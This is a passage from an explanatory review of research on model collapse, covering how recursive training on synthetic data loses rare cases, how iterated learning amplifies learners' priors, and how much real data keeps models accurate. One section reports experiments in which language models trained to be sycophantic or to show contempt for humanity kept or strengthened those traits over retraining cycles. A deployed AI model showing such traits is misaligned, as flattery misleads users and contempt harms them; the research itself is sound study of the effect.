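Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same result because they defined collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues ran a synthetic augmentation loop that kept the original face images, and a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. They counted any increase as collapse and concluded that keeping the real images only delays it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only an unlimited increase and concluded that keeping the real images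 avoids collapse. Both conclusions follow from the definitions, but a developer who needs realistic faces would care about the doubling under either one.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reinterpret the language-model experiment of Shumailov and colleagues. In their view, its results meet the definition of collapse as output unlike any real data, but not the definitions based on unlimited loss, merging categories or disappearing rare cases. Their judgement about rare cases is hard to accept, because the later models increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability, as would happen if rare cases were disappearing.

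Their forecast for large models trained on web data also depends on the definition of collapse. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average loss, because developers keep old data, add new data and filter for quality. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but don't know how many or how quickly.

### The cost of keeping everything

People who worry about collapse can object that accumulation requires ever more computation. If every generation adds an equal batch, the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. Training all ten models then takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times as much computation as training the first, compared with 10 times under replacement. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the cost of full accumulation as prohibitive. Large developers have so far paid for much faster growth, though they may not be able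 to do so indefinitely. The third version of Llama, for example, trained on more than ten times as many tokens as the first.

Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a fixed training budget. They kept all real and synthetic data in a growing pool but trained each model on a random sample of constant size. They compared this scheme with the other two in five settings: bell curves, kernel density estimation, linear regression, fine-tuning on instructions and training language models on children's stories.

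In all five, the loss on real data was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

A calculation for the mean of a bell curve shows why. Each model now makes an additional sampling error because it trains on only part of the pool. This error carries over to the mean of the model's synthetic batch, but the batch makes up only 1/i of the pool, so the effect on later generations still shrinks as 1/i². The model's own sampling error doesn't shrink, because its training set never grows. In the long run, the expected squared error is about 2.9 times that of the first model, compared with about 1.64 times when each model trains on the full pool.

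The fixed budget thus weakens the protection but does not remove it, at least when the errors are random. The language-model experiments ran for far fewer generations than the bell-curve simulations, so they are weaker evidence that the loss levels off permanently.

### What a stable average can hide

Even if the increase in error is limited, accumulating synthetic data may be worse than not using it. In linear regression, a model trained only on the original examples would keep the first model's error. If synthetic data accumulates indefinitely, the error approaches 1.645 times that level, about the same as discarding 39% of a large original dataset and using no synthetic data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves for a related setting that, with batches of equal size, the error under accumulation eventually rises with every generation towards its limit.

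The language models trained on stories seem to contradict this, because their loss fell as synthetic data accumulated. But they made only one pass through each dataset, so a larger dataset also meant more training. In another of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, adding synthetic stories lowered the loss, but repeating the real ones lowered it more. The smallest model, trained on a fifth of the original stories, had a loss of 2.56 after one pass. By the fourth generation, with three synthetic batches added, the loss had fallen to 2.28. Three passes through the real stories alone brought it down to 1.99, with less training in total.

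Average loss can also rise very little while a model gets much worse on rare cases. Suppose 1% of real text is continuations that models never generate, and each model learns the exact proportions in its training data. In the tenth generation under accumulation, only a tenth of the data is original, so the model gives these continuations a tenth of their true probability. Its loss on each of them rises by log 10 ≈ 2.3, but its average loss over all text rises by less than 0.025. By the hundredth generation, their probability is a hundredth of its true value, and the average loss has still risen by less than 0.05.

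Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a loss of this kind in their generated faces. Under accumulation, with the original photographs in every training set, the faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories. The network could still reconstruct a photograph of someone wearing glasses, so it could still represent glasses, but it rarely generated them in new faces.

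## The view that repeated learning from outputs amplifies the learner's own biases

A learner's inductive bias shifts the data in the same direction every generation. On this view, a long chain of learners gradually turns any starting data into whatever is easiest for them to learn. Sampling error, by contrast, has no preferred direction, though over many generations it can remove a rare item or, occasionally, make it dominant.

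Linguists developed this view to explain why all human languages share certain features. People learn their language from speakers who learned it the same way, a process called iterated learning. Recursive training is also iterated learning, since each network learns from the output of an earlier one.

### Why a chain of learners forgets its data

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule:

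P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a possible rule and d is the data that the learner sees. The prior, P(h), is the probability that the learner assigns to the rule before seeing any data, so it expresses inductive bias as a number. P(d | h) is the probability that the rule would produce these data, and P(d) is the average of P(d | h) over all rules, weighted by the prior. The posterior, P(h | d), is the probability that the learner assigns to the rule after seeing the data. Each learner draws one rule at random from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner, which has the same prior.

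Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a learner holds a given rule converges, along the chain of learners, to that rule's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw. For example, two rules, A and B, might have priors of 0.7 and 0.3, with each learner seeing one observation that points to its teacher's rule 90% of the time.

- If the observation points to A, the posterior of A is (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.955.
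- If it points to B, the posterior of A is (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.206.

A learner whose teacher used A therefore switches to B with probability 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.794 ≈ 0.12. A learner whose teacher used B switches to A with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 ≈ 0.28. The chain is in balance when A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.3, because switches in both directions are then equally common (0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28). If the first teacher uses B, the probability of A is 28% after one learner, 65% after five and almost 70% after ten.

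The general proof starts with a teacher whose rule is drawn from the prior. The data d then occur with probability P(d), and summing P(h | d) · P(d) over all possible data gives P(h), so the next learner's rule follows the prior too. The chain approaches the prior from any starting point, as long as it can eventually get from every rule to every other. Unlike the original data, which affect the chain only once, the prior affects it in every generation.

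In a chain of this kind, the bias gains influence relative to the original data until the data no longer matter. The chain does not exaggerate the bias itself, since rule B keeps its 30%.

More data per generation slows this down. With three observations per learner, the switching probabilities fall to about 0.034 and 0.079. The chain reaches the same long-run distribution, but the influence of its starting point takes about four times as long to fade. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) derives a bound that implies learners with 20 observations would switch less than once in 30,000 generations.

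Chazelle and Wang also proved that a chain can keep its original rule indefinitely if the amount of data grows with the logarithm of the number of generations. In the example, each learner has at least a 95% chance of still using B if the number of observations rises from 31 for the first learner to 74 for the thousandth and 117 for the millionth. Barzilai and Shamir's result for accumulated data requires similarly slow growth.

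### Learners that always pick the likeliest rule

The outcome changes if learners choose the rule with the highest posterior instead of drawing one at random. Griffiths and Kalish derived formulas for two rules, which give these long-run shares of A and B for priors of 0.7 and 0.3:

| Observations | Learners draw from the posterior | Learners pick the likeliest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 70 : 30 | 50 : 50 |
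| Right 60% of the time | 70 : 30 | 100 : 0 |
| Half fit both rules equally, the rest are right 90% of the time | 70 : 30 | 92 : 8 |

When observations are correct 90% of the time, one observation outweighs the prior. Learners adopt whichever rule it supports, switch equally often in both directions, and show no bias. When observations are correct less than 70% of the time, they never outweigh the prior, and every learner chooses A.

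The last row is the strongest case for amplification. The learner chooses A after every ambiguous observation, because only the prior distinguishes the rules. The result would still be 92:8 if the priors were 0.51 and 0.49, so a chain can turn a slight preference for A into a near-uniform choice of A.

This matters for networks because, as Griffiths and Kalish note, gradient descent can be interpreted as a search for the most likely rule. Weight decay, for example, acts like a prior that favours small weights. A chain of networks could therefore exaggerate or hide a bias, depending on how ambiguous its data are.

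### Chains of people

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to redraw a picture of an owl from memory, each working from the previous person's drawing. After 20 copies, as Chazelle and Wang recount, the owl had become a cat. The theorem is hard to test with drawings because nobody has measured how strongly people are inclined to draw cats.

Psychologists later ran a more controlled test with 288 students in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw 50 examples of how the height of one bar depended on the width of another, then predicted the heights for 50 widths, half of them new. These predictions became the next student's examples. The first student in each chain learned from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

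Whatever data they started with, 28 of the 32 chains ended with a rising line. Three ended with a falling line and one did not settle. Earlier experiments had shown that people guess rising lines first and learn them fastest, so the result fits a prior that strongly favours rising lines but leaves some probability for falling ones. Nine generations are too few to show that the chains had reached equilibrium, or to tell whether the students sampled a rule from the posterior or chose the most likely one.

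Small neural networks can also magnify a bias in this way. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten networks each. The networks learned quantifiers, such as "some" and "all". "Some" is monotone because if some dogs are barking loudly, then some dogs are barking, an inference that fails for "an even number of". Individual networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily than others, and over the generations, the networks came to use monotone quantifiers even when the simulation started from random ones.

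### Self-distillation: the same bias applied again and again

A chain of learners can amplify a bias without random sampling. In self-distillation, a network trains on labelled examples, then a new network of the same design trains on the first one's predictions for the same inputs. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analysed a version of this in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, where each round finds the smoothest function whose average error against the current labels stays within a fixed limit.

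The labels can be split into independent components, each with a strength d. In their setting, a gentle curve has a large d and a rapid zigzag has a small one. Each round multiplies a component by

d / (c + d)

where c is larger when the round gives up more accuracy for smoothness. If c stays at 0.1, this much of each component remains:

| Strength d | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
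| 1 | 91% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.0006% |

If the true pattern has strength 1 and the noise in the labels has strength 0.01, each round makes the pattern ten times larger relative to the noise. But the pattern also shrinks by 38% after five rounds. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, but more rounds cause underfitting.

In the actual procedure, c changes from round to round. The permitted error stays the same while the labels shrink, until a function that is zero everywhere falls within that error. Mobahi and colleagues demonstrated this with 11 noisy points from a sine wave. Self-distillation first brought the fitted curve closer to the true wave, then flattened it, and after three rounds the curve collapsed to zero.

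They also ran more than ten rounds with two standard image classifier designs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Accuracy on the original training labels fell, while accuracy on new images first rose and then fell. The theory covers only a squared-error loss and, at best, very wide networks, but they saw the same pattern with the usual loss for classifiers.

Self-distillation differs from stopping training early. When Mobahi and colleagues stopped fresh networks at the same training loss as the self-distilled ones, the two groups had different accuracy on new images. Both methods reduce complicated patterns, but self-distillation does so again in every round.

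Self-distillation keeps the real inputs, so it cannot lose rare ones, but it does lose details of how the labels depend on the inputs. It loses the details that fit the learner's bias worst first. This order is nearly the reverse of ordinary training, in which networks tend to learn simple patterns first and more complicated ones later.

### From human languages to model collapse

A language needs more than simplicity to be useful. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) reviews experiments in which unstructured languages became compositional, so that the meaning of an expression came from the meanings of its parts. Each learner saw only a few examples. Reusable parts survive this kind of transmission better than separate names because someone who has never heard the word for "three blue squares" can still produce it if the language has parts for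 "three", "blue" and "square".

However, a language with one word for everything is even easier to learn. In later experiments by Kirby and colleagues, chains of learners who did not have to communicate produced such degenerate languages. When learners also had to make themselves understood, their languages became compositional.

Smith, Kirby and colleagues applied this idea to language models in a letter to *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024). As Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues summarise it in *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), the need to be expressive might keep models from converging on a few uninformative sentences and from producing a growing long tail of uninterpretable text. Both problems resemble what Shumailov and colleagues saw in later generations of their models.

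Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the languages that people and models develop when they have to communicate. They gave 15 pairs of people random names for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number, then had one partner name a picture and the other identify it. Another 15 people played with the language model Llama 3 70B, which learned from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Pairs of models had already played the same game.

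All the groups learned to communicate. But the model pairs' languages were less varied than the human pairs' languages, and more often used one name for several meanings. Languages that a person and a model developed together were closer to the human ones. The need to communicate therefore did not remove the effect of the learners' biases.

Ren and colleagues make a more formal argument in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). According to Guo, Wu and Yiu's *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues proved that if learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference, then the theorem of Griffiths and Kalish applies to language models, and repeated self-training steadily amplifies their prior biases. Ren and colleagues' experiments also used learning from prompts, so they did not test what happens when training changes the weights.

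### Ten generations of two language models

Guo and colleagues did test this, with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models with about 7 billion weights each. They began with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts. The next model was a fresh copy of the original pretrained model, fine-tuned on those continuations for three epochs. Restarting gave every learner the same prior, as the theorem requires. They ran each condition with five random seeds and compared three filters:

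- No filter: the next model trains on all the continuations.
- Random filter: it trains on a random 70%.
- Quality filter: it trains on the 70% that score highest with a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B. The scores reflect whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements are consistent, and whether its meaning survives summarising.

The quality filter represents a listener who has to understand the text. The random filter removes the same amount of text regardless of its meaning.

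The main measure was systematic structure, the correlation between how similar sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in form. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The bank sent a bill to its customer" express the same roles in the same positions, so pairs like this raise it. For LLaMA-2, it changed as follows:

| Generation | No filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
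| Original text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Accuracy followed the same pattern on a separate test, which involved translating new combinations of words into logical formulas. Without a filter, it rose from 34% to 39% and then fell to 21%, while with the quality filter it ended at 41%. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

Guo and colleagues argue that the initial rise supports the cultural explanation, because ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only decline. On the cultural explanation, the models' bias towards simple patterns first makes language more regular. Because the models have no need to communicate, the same bias then erodes the distinctions that sentences need.

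The rise in structure score might instead come from removing inconsistencies in the original text. To check this, the researchers started another chain from artificial text with a fully regular grammar. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The 0.02 rise is small, given that the five runs from natural text ended between 0.29 and 0.33. The similar end points are better evidence for the theorem, because they suggest that the influence of the starting text was fading.

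The theorem does not predict a rise followed by a fall. With two rules, as in the example above, the probabilities move steadily towards the prior, but when there are more rules, a property that depends on all of them can rise and then fall along the way.

The sampling settings also had a large effect. Guo and colleagues normally used a temperature of 0.8 and top-p sampling at 95%, which both favour typical text. At temperature 1, structure peaked one generation later and was still 0.37 after ten generations, compared with 0.24 at temperature 0.5. Part of the change therefore comes from how the models produced text rather than how they learned.

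The difference between the two filters is the clearest result because both removed the same amount of text. Scoring with Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, gave nearly the same outcome. But the quality filter introduced the preferences of a model outside the chain, so it does not isolate the effect of the need to communicate. This is one study with five seeds, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that with so few runs, their nominal 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only about 81–83% of the time.

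### Which structures disappear first

Guo and colleagues tracked 50 types of sentence construction in LLaMA-2's unfiltered output. They counted a construction as surviving as long as its contribution to the text's variety, measured by entropy, stayed above half its original level.

| Kind of construction | Example | Average last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | Rhetorical questions | 3.1 |
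| Pragmatic | "It was Mary who left" | 4.2 |
| Morphological | Passives and comparatives | 6.1 |
| Syntactic | "Mary read the book" | 8.7 |

Guo and colleagues explain the order in which constructions are lost by saying that models are good at producing well-formed sentences but less good at using language appropriately in context. Frequency is a simpler explanation. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%, and a construction's frequency correlated strongly with how long it lasted (0.73). Guo and colleagues report no comparison of equally common constructions, so the loss of rare cases through sampling could account for much of the order. Their predictions were also inconsistent, and one list puts syntactic constructions before morphological ones, the opposite of what they found.

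Verb forms are better evidence of the models' own bias. In a set of 200 English verbs, the proportion of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87 over ten generations. By generation 3 the models wrote "wringed" instead of "wrung", but they didn't replace "went" with "goed" until generation 10. Regularity also increased in German, from 0.48 to 0.70, and in Turkish, from 0.71 to 0.91.

Sampling error can remove "wrung" from the training text, but replacing it with "wringed" requires a general rule. The chain was therefore replacing memorised exceptions with a simpler rule that is wrong for English. The quality filter slowed this change, and the proportion of regular forms in English reached only 0.71.

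### Traits that a model did not start with

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that a model's traits rarely grow stronger when each generation trains on the previous one's output. They first trained models to show one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. In each cycle, the current model answered questions about personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the initial model trained on the answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

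Traits mostly faded or stayed constant. When Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, started with 24 examples of superstitious optimism and passed on 30 or 40 answers per cycle, the trait grew stronger, but with 26 starting examples it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger samples kept traits steady, in some cases for 20 cycles. When the experiment used free-form documents instead of answers, the trait increased by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 runs. Where traits grew in these experiments, the text usually became less coherent, and one model eventually wrote almost nothing but emojis.

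These results count against the simple claim that self-training amplifies whatever a model does, but they fit the theorem quite well. The starting examples added the trait, so it was not part of the initial model's prior. A chain that keeps returning to the initial model should gradually lose the trait, and lose it more slowly when each generation passes on more data.

The outcome was different when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Traits often grew until they became extreme when each cycle continued from the previous weights, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the initial weights. Unlike simple imitation, this training explicitly rewards moving away from the initial model. Still, the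 comparison suggests that traits kept growing because each model inherited its predecessor's changes.

### How far the theorem fits trained networks

Guo and colleagues describe the link between iterated learning and fine-tuning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. They acknowledge that nobody has established when gradient descent approximates sampling from a posterior. They also cite work showing similar dynamics in non-Bayesian learners, which supports the general direction of change but not a precise end point.

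A shared prior is the easiest condition to meet, since each generation can restart from the same model. If each model instead inherits the previous one's weights, the prior changes with each generation, and the theorem no longer determines where the chain will end.

The sampling condition can be relaxed. Griffiths and Kalish showed that the data converge in the same way if learners average the predictions of all rules, weighted by the posterior, instead of drawing one rule. A model that learns from examples in its prompt might approximate this averaging. Researchers already use iterated learning to measure language models' priors, for instance about everyday quantities. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to check whether a model's answers vary as this method requires or are deterministic.

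Learners in the theorem also know how their teachers produce data. A network trained on text sampled at temperature 0.8 does not correct for the variety lost in sampling, so a chain of such networks can move past the prior and produce increasingly typical text.

The amount of data is another reason for doubt. In the two-rule example, 20 observations made switching extremely rare. An ideal Bayesian learner with 50,000 passages should change common patterns very slowly, yet the models in Guo and colleagues' experiment changed substantially within ten generations. Biased sampling and imperfect training probably caused much of that change.

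The theorem assumes that each learner sees only its predecessor's output. If every learner also sees the original data, the same argument shows that the chain settles instead at the posterior given those data. Suppose one original observation points to B, and every learner sees it alongside a new one from its teacher. The chain then settles at 21% for A and 79% for B, the same probabilities a single learner would reach from the original observation alone. For ideal learners, keeping the original data therefore stops the prior from taking over completely, though the prior still has a large influence if there are few original observations.

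## How much real data is enough

Keeping the original data limits how far a chain of models can drift, but this doesn't settle how much of the training data has to be real. Two well-known answers seem to conflict. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Strong Model Collapse* that more data eventually stops helping unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They give 1% as an example of a synthetic share large enough to have this effect, but Ott reports their figure as 0.1%. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found in *Lost in Retraining* that a single outside data point in each round can prevent collapse, even when the model generates everything else.

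Both results can be true because they use different definitions of collapse and make different assumptions about where the synthetic data come from.

### Why a tiny synthetic share can stop progress

Dohmatob and colleagues analysed linear regression. A model trains once on n examples with d inputs each, and it cannot tell which examples are synthetic. The real answers follow one rule and the synthetic answers follow a slightly different one. When n is much larger than d, the error on real data is

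error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers, p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² is the average squared difference between the true and false rules' answers to the same input. The model learns a rule that lies a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the false one, which adds p²c² to the squared error. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. In this study, collapse means that the error stops falling as the dataset grows.

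With 100 inputs and σ² = c² = 1, the formula gives these limits:

| Synthetic share | Error that never goes away | Dataset size at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million |

If 0.1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data stops improving the model, but only once the model is extremely accurate. The theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows without bound, and the damage in that limit can be very small.

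It also assumes that c stays the same as the dataset grows, so the synthetic data come from a source that never improves. A generator trained on T real examples by the same method would have a c² of about σ²d/T, which shrinks as T grows.

Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not remove the limit. Once there are many real examples per input, the best weight for the synthetic ones is close to zero, which is nearly the same as discarding them. To apply the weights, a developer would also need to know which examples are synthetic.

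Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted plateau in small networks that classified handwritten digits, but only a slowdown in language models. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, on mixtures of existing children's stories and new ones generated by another copy of the model. Even moderate shares of synthetic stories made the loss fall more slowly, and the researchers expect the loss to level off eventually. When they trained on synthetic stories alone, deeper models did better than shallower ones below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

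### What one outside data point can do

Jangjoo and colleagues studied exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes bell curves and the Poisson distribution of random counts. In each round, they refit the model to M of its own samples and m outside data points, then discard all of these data. Without outside data or some built-in preference, the model ends up producing only a few of the possible outputs, which they call collapse.

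With outside data, the model's parameters θ keep fluctuating but settle into a stable distribution, provided that the expression below adds up to a finite total:

P(θ) ∝ e^(−2m·D(q, θ))

Here D measures how poorly a model with parameters θ matches q, the distribution of the outside data. M does not appear because it affects two opposing forces equally. In each round, sampling error shifts the parameters with a variance proportional to 1/M, and the outside points pull them back with a strength proportional to m/M. Both effects weaken by the same factor as M grows, so their balance stays the same. One outside point per round can therefore be enough, however much data the model generates.

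But a stable distribution may be very inaccurate. For Poisson counts with a true average of a, the formula implies that the model's average varies around a with variance a/(2m). Estimating a directly from k real observations gives a variance of a/k. With one outside point per round, the model's average is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from two real observations, even if the model adds a million points of its own.

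The model does worse on rare events. If the true average is 0.1 and m is 1, the model's average is below 0.01 about half the time. This chain has not collapsed by Jangjoo and colleagues' definition, but it has by the one in *Strong Model Collapse*, because generating more data does not reduce the error. The regression model with 1% synthetic data has also not collapsed in Jangjoo and colleagues' sense, since its answers remain varied and almost correct.

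*Physical Review Letters* published the study in May 2026. Jangjoo and colleagues are more cautious than some of the coverage, which presented it as a remedy for large language models. They point out that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. In one of their examples, every possible output has its own parameter, so an outside data point can restore only the one lost output it contains. In Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, Roudi said the next step is to test larger and more complex models.

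### When new real data keep arriving

Neither study covers accumulation with a steady supply of new real data, which is closer to how the web grows. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this case for bell curves. Each round adds a batch of real and synthetic samples to a pool, and the next model trains on the whole pool, with no labels to show which samples are real.

Suppose that the pool's mean is slightly wrong. New synthetic samples repeat the error on average, and only the real ones correct it. If the pool grows by 1% and a share r of the new samples is real, the error shrinks by about r × 1%. Old errors therefore fall in proportion to N^(−r), where N is the size of the pool, and their squares fall as N^(−2r). The squared error from fresh sampling noise falls as 1/N. The slower of the two determines the result, so the rate changes when half of the new data is real:

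| Real share of new data | Growth of the pool that halves the squared error |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | About 10¹⁵ times |

Any fixed share of real data eventually brings the error to zero, but at 1% this happens too slowly to be useful in practice. Even at 10% real data, a pool of a million samples in Turgeman and Tirer's simulations estimated the mean only about as accurately as 100 real samples alone would. The pool contained about 100,000 real samples, so a perfect detector of synthetic data would have increased the effective sample size a thousandfold.

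The real share can even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so slowly. With batches of equal size, the error vanishes exactly when the sum

r₁/1 + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + …

grows without limit, where rₜ is the real share of batch t. Each term is roughly the amount of new real data as a share of the whole pool. A real share of 1/ln t, which is 22% in the 100th batch and 11% in the 10,000th, meets the condition. A share of 1/√t, which is 10% and 1% at the same points, does not, and the error then levels off above zero.

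Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models repeatedly on CIFAR-10 photographs. When a quarter of each new batch was synthetic, image quality improved at nearly the same rate as with real images alone. When all the added images were synthetic, quality never improved, though it did not get steadily worse either. When a high share of each batch was synthetic but some was real, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

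*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) extends the guarantee beyond bell curves to any learner whose error on n real examples falls at least as fast as n^(−p). If a share r of every new batch is real, then after t rounds the error is at most proportional to t^(−r) or t^(−p), whichever falls more slowly, apart from a logarithmic factor when r equals p. For the mean of a bell curve, p = 1/2, so the threshold is r = 1/2, as before.

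Their result implies that learners that improve slowly need a surprisingly small share of real data to keep improving at the same rate. If p is 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data even without contamination. A real share just above 10% is enough to keep this rate, because the learner itself limits progress. The proof assumes that the learner achieves this rate on mixtures of real and synthetic data as well as on real data, which is hard to verify for a neural network.

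### Errors that more data cannot correct

These guarantees assume that each model samples faithfully from what it has learned. Its errors are then mostly random, and new real data gradually correct them. Wang and colleagues show that if the "real" data have a constant bias, training converges on the biased distribution instead.

Sampling that favours typical outputs introduces a similar constant bias. Suppose each model generates data with only 70% of the variance it has learned. If half of every new batch is real, the variance of the pool settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.7), or 77% of the true value. If a tenth is real, it settles at 27%. More rounds with the same real share do not help. Dohmatob and colleagues describe this situation, in which the synthetic data stay wrong by a fixed amount. The theorems therefore conflict largely because they make different assumptions about whether the synthetic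 data improve as the models do.

Classification adds another difficulty, because a classifier chooses between answers instead of averaging them. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that minimise the number of errors on all the data so far. Suppose the first model gets some cases wrong because it saw no similar examples. In later rounds, people label some of these cases correctly and the model labels the rest as it did before. If the model supplies more than half of the labels, the wrong answer has a majority and the next model learns it too. Amin and colleagues proved that the error can then stop falling, even for a classifier that only has to find a cut-off point on a line.

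This is a limit of the training method, since other methods can learn the correct rule at any level of contamination below 100%. Those methods put no limit on computation, so they are not yet practical. Giving more weight to the first, entirely real batch is much simpler, and it reduces the error in estimating a mean when most of the new data is synthetic. This requires knowing only how old the data are, not who or what produced each example.

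On the web, models also learn from one another's output. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent this as a network of models and data sources, and define collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of real data would produce. A model can avoid collapse without seeing any real data directly, if the models it learns from are linked to a stable source. But a model that learns partly from real data can still collapse if it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output, because that model's errors keep growing.

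### Rare cases set a higher requirement

An amount of real data that is enough for the average case may be far too little for rare ones. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, tried to forecast when a chain of models loses rare cases. Each generation trained on 128 examples, of which a fixed number were new real data and the rest came from the previous model. They counted a chain as failed if, after six rounds, the model produced the most characteristic examples of a rare group less than half as often as they appear in the real data.

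Running hundreds of chains for every setting would be expensive, so they made the forecast in two steps:

1. They trained many separate models for one generation each and measured how often each produced the rare group, depending on how many rare examples it had trained on.
2. They combined these measurements with the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare examples, and repeated the calculation for six rounds.

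The forecast risk of failure was wrong by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine kinds of generator on two-dimensional test data. It was wrong by 16.4 points for a tenth kind, a common type of diffusion model, because the model's behaviour changed from one round to the next. The method therefore works only when later generations respond to their data in the same way as the first.

Zhang and colleagues also used a dataset of small pictures of clothes and accessories, adding noise to some of the synthetic examples. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. In one setting, the risk of failure dropped below 20% somewhere between 72 and 112 real examples out of 128, so a majority of real data was not necessarily enough. With datasets this small, the exact numbers are a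 poor guide to large models. Still, the study shows why no share of real data is safe in every case, because the share needed depends on how rare the group is, how large the dataset is and how much risk is acceptable.

### How much of the web AI has written

Applying any of these results to current models requires knowing how much of the new data is synthetic. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, ran a detector on 10,000 random English-language web pages from July 2026. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. In 2026, the share was about 9% on .com addresses, 5% on .org, and 1% on .edu and .gov.

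Many of these pages are older than modern chatbots. The detector flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, Pew Research Center found publication dates on only 10–15% of pages, and those pages are not a random sample of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They examined 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

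The difference in languages cannot explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Unlike Pew, they corrected for AI text that detectors miss and human text that detectors flag by mistake. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and weighted their sample to represent the whole archive. Detector error alone would account for the gap if Pew's detector caught slightly less than 40% of the relevant pages. The true share is probably closer to the higher figure, but both figures depend on how reliably software can recognise AI writing.

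The share of new pages that contain AI text matters more for Turgeman and Tirer's threshold than the share of the whole web. If about 35% of new pages contain AI text, most new data is still real, and the estimated mean of a bell curve would improve at nearly its normal rate. This comparison is rough because a page with AI-edited text may be mostly human-written, and developers do not train on a random sample of the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most widely linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked, so a developer who prefers well-linked sites will collect less of it.

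### Pretraining with a known synthetic share

Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that rephrased and augmented web text commonly supplies tens of billions to trillions of tokens for pretraining. The synthetic share of a training set can therefore be much higher than the synthetic share of the web.

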